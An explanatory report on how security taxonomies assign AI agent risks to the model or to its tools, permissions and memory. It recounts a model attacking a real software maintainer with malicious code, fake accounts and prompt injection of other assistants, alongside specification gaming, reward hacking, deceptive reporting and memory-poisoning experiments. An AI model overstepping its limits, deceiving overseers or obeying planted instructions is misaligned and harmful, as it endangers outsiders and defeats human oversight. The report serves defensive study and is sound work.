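# Model Misalignment and System Risk in Security Taxonomies for AI Agents

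## What an AI agent is made of, and what a risk taxonomy sorts

An AI agent is a software system in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents write code, answer customers, approve invoices and maintain servers, often with little human supervision. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent may send a mistaken payment before anyone checks it.

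Government agencies, industry groups, companies and AI safety researchers have responded with security taxonomies, which are organised lists of the ways agents can fail or come under attack. The lists differ on where many of the dangers belong. Model-level misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, with no attacker involved. System-level risks arise from how people connect the parts of the system, what powers they give it and what information reaches it. Although the definitions are distinct, actual failures are often hard to classify as one or the other.

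### The parts of an agent system

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, asked industry and researchers for advice on securing agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model "tools to take a range of discretionary actions". Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, repeats the definition almost word for word in October, but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

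The model is the trained network and its weights, the numbers learned during training. It takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It cannot open a file on its own. The scaffold is the software that turns the model into an agent by supplying instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Tools are functions that the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for them, such as searching the web, querying a database or sending an email.

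NIST's definition leaves out memory and permissions, which both matter later in this report. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, counts both as parts of an agent in guidance it wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which persists in outside storage. Permissions are what the accounts and keys behind the tools allow the agent to do.

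These boundaries are less clear in actual code. OWASP notes that most developers build the capabilities into a single application rather than running them as separate services. The memory, for example, may be a few lines of code that paste old notes into a prompt.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a company runs an agent to help manage its cloud storage. A manager asks the agent to find out why last month's storage bill went up and to email back a summary.

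The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions written by the company's engineers, a description of each available tool, the manager's request, and a note from long-term memory that this manager likes figures broken down by department. It sends all of this to the model as one long text. The model returns a short text that names the billing tool and the month, but nothing has happened outside the model yet.

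The scaffold reads that output and calls the billing service, using the agent's own account. The service checks that the account has permission to read bills, then returns a table. The scaffold adds the table to the prompt and calls the model again. The new output names a different tool, which lists folders by size, and the listing shows that the video team's folder has doubled. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent as software that runs this loop of prompting a model, acting on the output, and putting the result into the next prompt.

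In a larger system, the first agent might hand the writing to a second one with its own model and prompt. The second agent works from what the first passes along, so if the first attributed the big folder to the wrong department, the second will probably repeat the error. Finally, the scaffold sends the email, saves a note about the job to memory, and stops.

None of this changed the model's weights. The agent could still behave differently next week because its memory now holds a new note, a tool returns different data, or an engineer has changed the account's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that even an identical prompt can lead to a different action, since models generate their output partly by chance.

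### The vocabulary of security

A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm, and an attacker is a person or group who tries to cause one. NIST's online glossary defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger. According to IEEE's *Vulnerability* page for engineers, a weakness leads to harm only when a threat agent has a path to it and is capable of exploiting it. Risk combines how far something threatens a system with how bad the outcome would be.

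Security engineers traditionally assess harm by its effect on three properties. Confidentiality means information reaches only those with a right to it. Integrity means data and systems stay correct and free of unauthorised changes. Availability means people can use data and systems when they need to. An agent that emails the payroll to a stranger breaks confidentiality, one that rewrites an invoice breaks integrity, and one that takes a server offline breaks availability.

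None of those three sentences mentions an attacker, but much of the vocabulary was developed to describe attacks. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as a system "being forced to misperform", with outputs that serve the attacker's objective. They exclude failures that happen without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. That limit is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it leaves out damage that an agent does without being forced. NIST's January request explicitly includes such damage, counting as a security risk the chance that an uncompromised model threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability by its own behaviour.

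The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text in an agent's input and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. The weakness comes from the loop described above. A language model receives commands and data in one stream, whereas a conventional program can keep them apart, so a sentence in a retrieved document can look much like the user's request. For example, an attacker could leave a file in the company's storage and use its name to instruct any agent auditing the folders to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Attackers can also type hostile instructions directly, but when the injection is indirect, as in these examples, the victim is often the agent's own user, who never sees the text.

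Vassilev and colleagues found no defence that stops every injection technique, and suggest that designers plan for attacks to succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material. That makes the old rule of *least privilege* more valuable. NIST defines it as restricting each user, and each process acting for a user, to the minimum access that the assigned task requires. If the agent's account can read bills and folder names but cannot open contracts, the hostile file name can do very little damage. The rule also limits the damage from accidental errors.

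Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll script. A script's author knows every step in advance and can list the access each one needs. People give agents loosely specified goals because they don't want to work out the steps, so somebody has to guess what access the job will take, and it is tempting to grant too much. One of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

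### What a taxonomy is for

Security engineers often do threat modelling before they build a system. OWASP reduces this exercise to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond to those dangers, and whether the response was good enough. A taxonomy lists possible answers to the second question in terms that different organisations can share. NIST says the purpose of its own taxonomy is to provide this common language. The draft successor, which NIST (2026) opened for comment in November, adds a separate index of attacks on agentic systems.

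The categories then shape the answer to the third question. NIST groups possible defences into three levels. Model-level controls change the model, for instance by training it to resist prompt injection. System-level controls include restricting data and tools, monitoring continuously, and wording the prompts carefully. Human oversight controls include requiring a person's approval before a consequential action. A team that believes its problem lies in the model will look first at model-level controls and may never consider the other two levels.

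Model misalignment and system risk also require different tests. A tester can look for a bad tendency in a model before any customer has it by running it through many invented situations with simulated tools. Those tests will not reveal that one customer's agent has a key to the wrong database. Someone has to inspect that customer's installation to find the key, and repeat the inspection when the tools or permissions change.

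NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without direction from anyone. Responders look for an intruder in a cybersecurity incident, but in a control incident they have to work out why their own agent did what it did.

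Above all, a risk's category determines who is expected to fix it. Model risks go to the developer who trains the model, and system risks go to the deployer, who chooses the tools and grants the permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate arranges its advice this way, with design guidance mainly for developers and operating guidance mainly for vendors and operators. A misclassified risk goes to someone who usually cannot fix it, because deployers usually cannot retrain the models they rent and developers usually cannot see what access their customers have granted. If people blame the model for a problem caused by a careless permission, the permission stays in place while everyone waits for a better model. Blaming a permission for a tendency of the model leads one customer to tighten its settings, while the developer keeps shipping the model with the same tendency to all the others.

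In practice, the allocation is less clear-cut. OWASP's recommended defences against misaligned behaviour require work from two different organisations, one to train the model to refuse harmful tasks and the other to provide logging and human confirmation. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that when several agents share a task, investigators may struggle to determine which component or design choice caused an error. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and the agency's bulletin on the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the things to clarify.

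### The deleted backups

The manager at the company with the storage agent found its summary useful, so he or she now tells the agent to cut storage costs, and an engineer gives its account permission to delete files. The agent lists all the files by size and date of last use. The largest ones that nobody has opened for months are the backups, which the company keeps in case it loses the originals. The agent deletes them, the storage bill drops, and the agent reports success. There was no attacker, no software crashed, and the agent used a valid account for every deletion.

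The fault may lie in how the model interpreted the goal. Most people given that instruction would understand that the manager wanted to stop wasting money but still be able to recover from a disk failure. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. The Directorate calls this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. If that is what happened here, the developer needs to fix the model. But the manager never mentioned backups, and companies do sometimes pay to store old copies they no longer need. The prompt may not have shown that these were the only backups.

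The fault could also lie in the permission. If the agent's account had been unable to delete backups, the same output would have led to an error message, and the company would have lost nothing. But it is hard to say what access least privilege would have allowed, because an agent can hardly cut storage costs without deleting, moving or compressing something. To grant the right amount of access, the engineer would have had to know beforehand which files mattered, and the company wanted the agent partly to work that out.

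The third candidate is the missing approval step. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, and gives deleting critical records as an example. It recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is required. A manager would probably have stopped on seeing the word "backups" on a confirmation screen, but might have clicked yes to a list of four hundred folder names.

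Aikido, a security company, mentions cost optimisers that delete backups, like the agent in this example, in its summary of OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025). It puts them under the heading of rogue agents, which it describes as "compromised or misaligned". Nobody compromised this agent, so the fault under that heading appears to lie in the model. But the remedies Aikido lists are governance, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), behavioural monitoring and kill switches, and a deployer could put all of them in place without changing the model's weights.

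Asking what would have prevented the loss does not settle whether it was a failure of the model either. The backups would have survived if the model had interpreted the goal better, if its permission had been narrower, or if the approval screen had been well designed. Since all three had to go wrong, calling the loss a model failure requires a further reason to single out the model.

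## What makes a risk a property of the model

One deletion cannot show that the storage agent's model was at fault, because a vague request or chance could have led to the same result. Singling out the model requires a pattern. If the same model destroys things that people obviously want to keep, in many kinds of job and for many employers, the model is what those cases have in common.

Model-level misalignment is a model's own tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, even without an attacker. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have set.

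A tendency here is the rate at which a model behaves in a certain way across a stated range of situations. A model that deletes needed backups in one storage job out of a thousand has such a tendency, although someone watching a single job would almost certainly miss it. The tendency belongs to the model in the sense that it stays with the weights, so a second company that rents the model and builds a completely different scaffold around it gets the tendency too, even if nothing in its own installation ever triggers it.

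### Incapacity, honest error and obedience

A model that misreads dates may delete the wrong month's files. It lacks a skill, so its mistakes should not favor any one outcome, and it should sometimes keep files that ought to be deleted. In November 2025, AISI distinguished tests of what models can do from tests of whether they will misbehave when they get the chance, and called the second kind a significantly harder scientific problem.

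Incapacity can also hide misalignment, since a weak model may have a bad tendency but lack the skill to act on it. Conversely, a developer can reduce a bad tendency and still release a model that does more damage when it misbehaves, because it is more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its new Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned release to date, but added that the model's skill in software and security made it more capable of working around restrictions.

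Honest error comes from wrong or missing information. If a file listing labels the only backups as duplicates, deleting them is a reasonable mistake, and a tester can check whether the label caused it by correcting the label and running the job again. Anthropic ran a similar test in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that it had wrongly assumed the company was in scope, though Anthropic still calls the conduct reckless because the model almost never checked that assumption.

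When an agent carries out a harmful request, that is misuse. If a spiteful employee tells the agent to destroy the backups, the aim comes from the employee. This case does not fit the definition perfectly, because a developer who trained the model to refuse such requests did not intend it to comply, and its failure to refuse is a defect in the model. But using one word for both requested and unrequested harm would be confusing, and "misalignment" is more useful for harm that nobody requested.

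### Specification gaming, reward hacking and deception

Specification gaming can happen whenever an agent's goal is incompletely specified, as in the earlier example of the agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime. Similarly, an agent told to make a program pass all its tests could delete the tests that fail. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so the behaviour is not rare.

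Reward hacking happens when the score a developer uses for training doesn't fully capture what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a coding model earns points for matching expected answers, and the answers are in a file it can open, training may teach it to copy them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) treats both specification gaming and reward hacking as optimising a proxy in place of the real objective. The difference still matters for a taxonomy because a user's badly worded goal can cause specification gaming in a single job without changing the model, while reward hacking in training changes the weights used in every later job.

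Deceptive behaviour is conduct that gives a person a false impression in a way that helps the agent finish its task or escape a check. For example, an agent behaves deceptively if it skips a slow integrity check on the backups and reports that the check succeeded. This definition leaves open what goes on inside the model, which is hard to establish. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets in its exercises because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic retracted this claim in September, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

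### An attack on a real software maintainer

AISI encountered all of these difficulties at once in July 2026, while measuring how well several models could break into computer networks. It used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers out of the research systems on 28 July and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

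Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected outsiders. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. AISI says the episode caused no real-world harm. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) summarised Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty.

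The system contributed a good deal. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the exercises ran without the safeguards that normally block attacks. According to the trade outlet Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that a configuration mistake had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. AISI also had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. It said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

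*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers replayed the incident to find out what the model contributed. A model can take in only so much text, so on long jobs a scaffold periodically replaces the full history with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to sixteen clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that attacking it would affect real people. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator replacing every tool, or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total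 of 225 per model.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all sixteen clarifications that the target was real. After about four clarifications, though, it answered more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would hurt a real person. When the researchers added a section that corrected the scope and ordered the model not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

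Mythos 5's arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated do not look like honest mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued fifteen kinds of bad argument that models gave for this conclusion, and found no clearly invalid argument for the opposite one. Mythos 5 used the bad arguments more than any other model tested. In one, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. In another, it reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so this must be it. Lack of capability is also a poor explanation, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors. The bad arguments became more frequent as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs an AI classifier judged that the incoming evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

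The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They admit that their evidence about training is indirect, and much of their other evidence depends on text the models produced.

### Rates across eight models

A replay of one incident might only reproduce a fluke, so AISI built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not try.

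| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
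| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect inability more than good conduct. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit a limit on text length before they could finish.

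Anthropic's newer models look far better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also more often raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of samples. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse elsewhere, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a dispute over whether improved training or awareness of testing explains the improvement. AISI's stated position is milder and leaves both explanations open.

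GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because its 32% may overstate what it would do to a real person. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the tool results were fabricated. AISI still recommends that evaluators take such conduct seriously. After all, in the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked them anyway.

### The argument for blaming the model

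These results allow a proper test of the reasoning that people use, usually without spelling it out, when they assign a risk to the model:

1. The tendency persists when the model's surroundings change.
2. It predicts what the model will do in new settings.
3. Removing it requires changing the model.

If all of that is true of some harmful conduct, the developer is the right party to fix it, and the deployer's settings are secondary.

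Mythos 5 meets the persistence condition within a limited range of tasks. Sixteen changes to the information it was given made no difference to its behavior, and it attacked outsiders in most of 100 varied exercises, all of which were security challenges with its safeguards off. Anthropic considers the misconduct in its own four incidents unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work, so the tendency may never appear there.

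Tests predict models' rankings better than their rates of harmful action. Anthropic built its own simulated exercise with no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI also found Mythos 5 the worst, but using AISI's 1% to forecast Opus 5's behaviour in Anthropic's exercise would have given a rate about thirty times too low. Part of that gap must come from counting different actions, but it is too wide to ignore. Anthropic's tests before release had failed to predict the incidents at all, because none of them mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality in a task that had no solution within its scope.

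The premise that only new weights can remove the tendency is close to circular if the tendency is defined as something in the weights. There is some evidence that retraining helps. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It found no single root cause of the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during its training runs.

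However, people usually want to remove the harm, and that does not require new weights. One prohibition in a summary cut Mythos 5's attacks from 25 of 25 samples to 3. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. So the argument is a good reason for a developer to retrain Mythos 5, but it does not justify deployers waiting until then to prevent harm.

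### When a tendency needs the right surroundings

Critics of model-centred testing raise a stronger objection about persistence. A tendency may appear only with certain tools, prompts or incentives, which makes it unclear why it should count as a property of the model. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a model's compliance under one kind of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole deployment and cannot be determined from the model alone. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, go further and trace even reward hacking and deception to weaknesses in an agent's architecture. On their account, an agent that reviews its past failures and rewrites its own prompts can develop strategic reward hacking through that loop, even though its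 weights would not change.

Developers partly accept the point. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic treats pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

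A risk can still be a property of the model when it depends on the model's surroundings. Glass breaks only when something hits it, but people call it fragile because a steel plate survives the same blow. Testers can make the same comparison with agents by running different models in the same environment.

### The swap test

The swap test changes first the model and then the system, holding the other fixed each time. Suppose a company runs two models on the same large batch of storage jobs, testing each with narrow access, which lets the agent delete only temporary files, and with broad access, which lets it delete anything. The company then counts the jobs in which the agent destroys something the company needed.

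| Invented harm rates | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Model B | 0.2% | 4.0% |

From the lowest rate to the highest is a rise of 3.9 percentage points. Changing the model alone, with access still narrow, adds 0.1 of a point. Widening access alone, with model A still in place, adds 0.3. The other 3.5 points appear only when model B has broad access:

4.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 3.5

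Most of the rise cannot be attributed to the model or the access alone, which an investigator can easily miss. Someone who swaps the model first and then widens the access will attribute 0.1 percentage points to the model and 3.8 to the access, while someone who widens the access first will attribute 0.3 to the access and 3.6 to the model. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives 1.85 points to the model and 2.05 to the access, but averaging is a convention, and it obscures the table's most useful finding, that fixing either one would remove at least nine-tenths of the harm. Going back to model A lowers the rate from 4.0% to 0.4%, and narrowing the access lowers it from 4.0% to 0.2%.

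The invented figures also show how a developer could miss the problem in good faith. With narrow access, the models differ by only 0.1 percentage points, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than 20,000 runs of each model. With broad access, a few hundred runs of each would be enough. A developer that tests only with narrow access would probably conclude that the models are equally safe.

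Studies usually carry out only part of the test. Anthropic ran its summer 2026 simulations of agent misconduct on models from six developers, varying the model but keeping the situations the same. AISI's 100 exercises did the same, and attack rates ranged from 0% to 60% across models. AISI's replays come closer to a full swap, because Järviniemi and colleagues tested each of ten models at nine levels of clarification. However, they varied information but not the breadth of tools or network access, so we can't tell from their results how much of the risk comes from combining Mythos 5 with an open connection.

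The answer would also depend on what the testers counted. If they count attempts, the choice of model makes a very large difference even in the same environment. Harm to outsiders, by contrast, falls to zero for every model when internet access is cut, for as long as the isolation holds. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, which protects outsiders from Mythos 5 during a test but doesn't change the model's weights.

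## Risks from tools, permissions and memory

Cutting the internet connection protected outsiders from a model with a bad tendency. But a model with no bad tendency can also do serious damage because of the tools it can call, the account those tools use, or the text it receives from memory. It only has to make an ordinary mistake or follow the wrong text.

### From a sentence to a payment

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives for €1,250.00, but the scan has lost the decimal point and the model reads €125,000. At this point, the error exists only in the model's output, which names the payment tool and the amount. The scaffold checks that the tool exists and that the amount is a number, then calls the bank, which accepts the agent's key and sends the money. Neither the scaffold nor the bank checks the amount against the invoice, so neither can catch the error.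 If the model misreads one invoice in 2,000 and the company receives 40,000 a year, the agent will make about twenty wrong payments a year.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) advises engineers to treat the model as an untrusted code generator and to validate its output before anything runs. Here the useful check would compare the amount with the original order. This check would work whichever model wrote the amount, which is a good reason to call this a system-level risk even though the mistake began in the model.

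### Permitted tools, forbidden results

Checking each tool call separately can miss problems that arise when an agent combines permitted calls. Suppose a company lets its agent read contracts so it can answer staff questions, and email suppliers so it can chase late deliveries. A supplier then writes to ask what delivery terms other suppliers get. To answer, the agent looks up the other contracts and emails back their terms. Both calls were within its permissions, but nobody had decided that it could share one supplier's terms with another.

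In tool chaining, an agent feeds the result of one tool into the next. An ordinary program also chains functions, but its author fixes the order in advance and a reviewer can read it. Fortune (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent whose "skills" let it open files, browse the web or run commands. The agent itself decides when to use a skill and how to combine several, so a small permission mistake can grow into something much worse. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns about sequences of tools that nobody anticipated.

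An agent with many tools has too many combinations to review in advance. Twenty tools make 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. It is more practical to restrict the agent based on what it has read. For example, the scaffold could block outside email for the rest of the session once the agent has read a confidential file. This rule would have stopped the reply to the supplier, but it would also stop the agent from sending suppliers copies of their own contracts, so people would be tempted to switch it off.

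### A count of 177,000 tools

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied what agents' tools can do, focusing on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers publish MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. After Stein removed duplicates, servers that no user had starred, and entries that were not working descriptions of a server, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools in total.

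A language model then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people with machine learning degrees each labelled 100 tools to check the results, and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools made up 36% of the tools published, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Payments are an exception, and the number of servers that can make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

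The download trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so the figures don't measure how often agents called the tools. They also leave out servers that run remotely, and Stein acknowledges that they may mostly reflect developers trying tools out.

Stein distinguishes the model, which determines an agent's tendency towards misaligned behaviour, from the available tools, which determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. This distinction fits many taxonomies. Tools do limit the harm an agent can do, since an agent with no means of paying cannot make a wrong payment. But whether a tool reads or acts is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. A tool that only reads web pages has to send a request to an address, and that address can contain text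 copied from a private file.

A list of tools is also less useful to an investigator when the tools are more general. An agent with a browser can do whatever the logged-in accounts allow, from reading the news to emptying a bank account. The harm therefore depends on permissions as well as tools. It is harder to judge whether the tendency to cause harm comes only from the model, and experiments on memory provide better evidence about this than a count of tools.

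### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with few rights gets it to use its greater rights on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate this with an agent that handles procurement. To avoid delays, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests from that tool to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments.

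The attacker never had permission to do either. The finance system checks the caller's identity and correctly finds that the procurement agent may approve payments. The logs then record a trusted agent doing its usual job, which delays detection. The agent passes on a request from a part of the system that its designers told it to trust, so the attack does not require a misaligned model.

A more cautious model could sometimes have refused, but caution alone would not be enough in another of the Directorate's scenarios. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the IT group entitled to delete logs. Clearing old logs is routine when an administrator requests it, so the agent can handle the request correctly only if the scaffold reliably identifies who is asking.

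A better system would send the requester's identity with every tool call and allow only actions that both the agent and the requester are permitted to take. The insider's request to delete logs would then fail even if the agent passed it on. The system has to check permissions at each call because, as the Directorate warns, attackers can exploit an approval that was granted at start-up and never reconsidered. Even this rule does little when the requester has extensive rights. If a finance director's own agent reads a hostile document, the attacker could use the director's permissions through the agent.

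### Context, long-term memory and documents

People use "memory" for several stores of text that last for different lengths of time. The context window is the text a model can process in one call, including the instructions, the conversation so far and recent tool results. Its contents normally disappear when the session ends. Long-term memory, such as the storage agent's note about its manager's preferences, carries over into later sessions. Retrieved documents come from a collection usually written by other people, such as a company's manuals. Software searches the collection for passages similar to the current request and pastes them into the context.

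Closing the session removes hostile text that exists only in the context window, but hostile text in long-term memory stays until someone finds and deletes the entry. A bad document in a shared collection can mislead every agent that searches that collection.

The model, though, receives all three as parts of one prompt. A stored note that the user wants copies of invoices sent to a certain address looks the same whether it came from the user or from a stranger's web page. In its definition of memory poisoning, Microsoft notes that once the false entry is in place, the assistant treats it as the user's legitimate preference.

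### One planted entry

Memory poisoning works only if the agent saves the hostile content, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. The attacker doesn't need to be present for the last two steps.

In April 2025, Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* reported a small experiment with an email assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and could read and write its own long-term memory. The first email it received contained an instruction to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address. The researchers then sent thirty ordinary emails, ten of which concerned internal code and needed a reply. The attack succeeded with four of those ten. With the other six, the assistant did not check its memory before replying.

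The researchers next changed the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before answering any email. The attack's success rate rose above 80%, though ten emails are too few for a precise rate. It rose because the new instruction made the assistant find the planted entry more reliably. Any sensible operator might add the same instruction to make the assistant more useful. Both tests used GPT-4o.

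In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on six newer models. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then measured separately how often the planted memory was saved, retrieved and acted on. When the model managed its own memory and the planted memory was meant to influence an agent's later actions, GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. Once saved, it was retrieved at least 94% of the time by a later request on a related subject. The models then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. Unrelated requests retrieved it in only 13% to 18% of cases.

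The difference between models is large, and Pulipaka and colleagues suspect that safety training explains some of Claude's resistance. But when they moved models between set-ups that imitated different companies' products, GPT-5.5 saved almost everything in the set-up modelled on OpenAI's product and considerably less in those modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. Claude stayed comparatively resistant to the agent-action entries even in more permissive set-ups.

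In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) changed only the memory system of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. They planted one piece of text in a tool result during the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The table shows the results for five publicly available memory systems.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Saved the planted text | Retrieved it in later tasks | Agent carried out the attacker's aim in later tasks |
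|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% |
| Letta | Layers of memory | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 8% |

Graphiti and Mem0 both end at 8%, but for different reasons. Mem0 often failed to save the text, perhaps because it reduces each session to a few facts. Graphiti nearly always saved it but retrieved it much less often. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only a list of relations without the instruction. Neither result seems to come from a deliberate defence. When the researchers tuned the planted text to each memory system, the rates in the last column rose to between 9% and 46%.

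An agent that has been in use for a while is harder to poison. When Yang and colleagues filled the agent's memory with about fifty ordinary conversations before a run of mixed tasks, it carried out the attacker's aim in at most about 5% of later tasks. But with Memora, it still did so at least once in 45% of the runs, so a low rate per task can leave someone who uses an agent every day at risk. Deleting the original poisoned entry may not end the problem, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can save a record of doing so and later retrieve that record as if it were an established practice.

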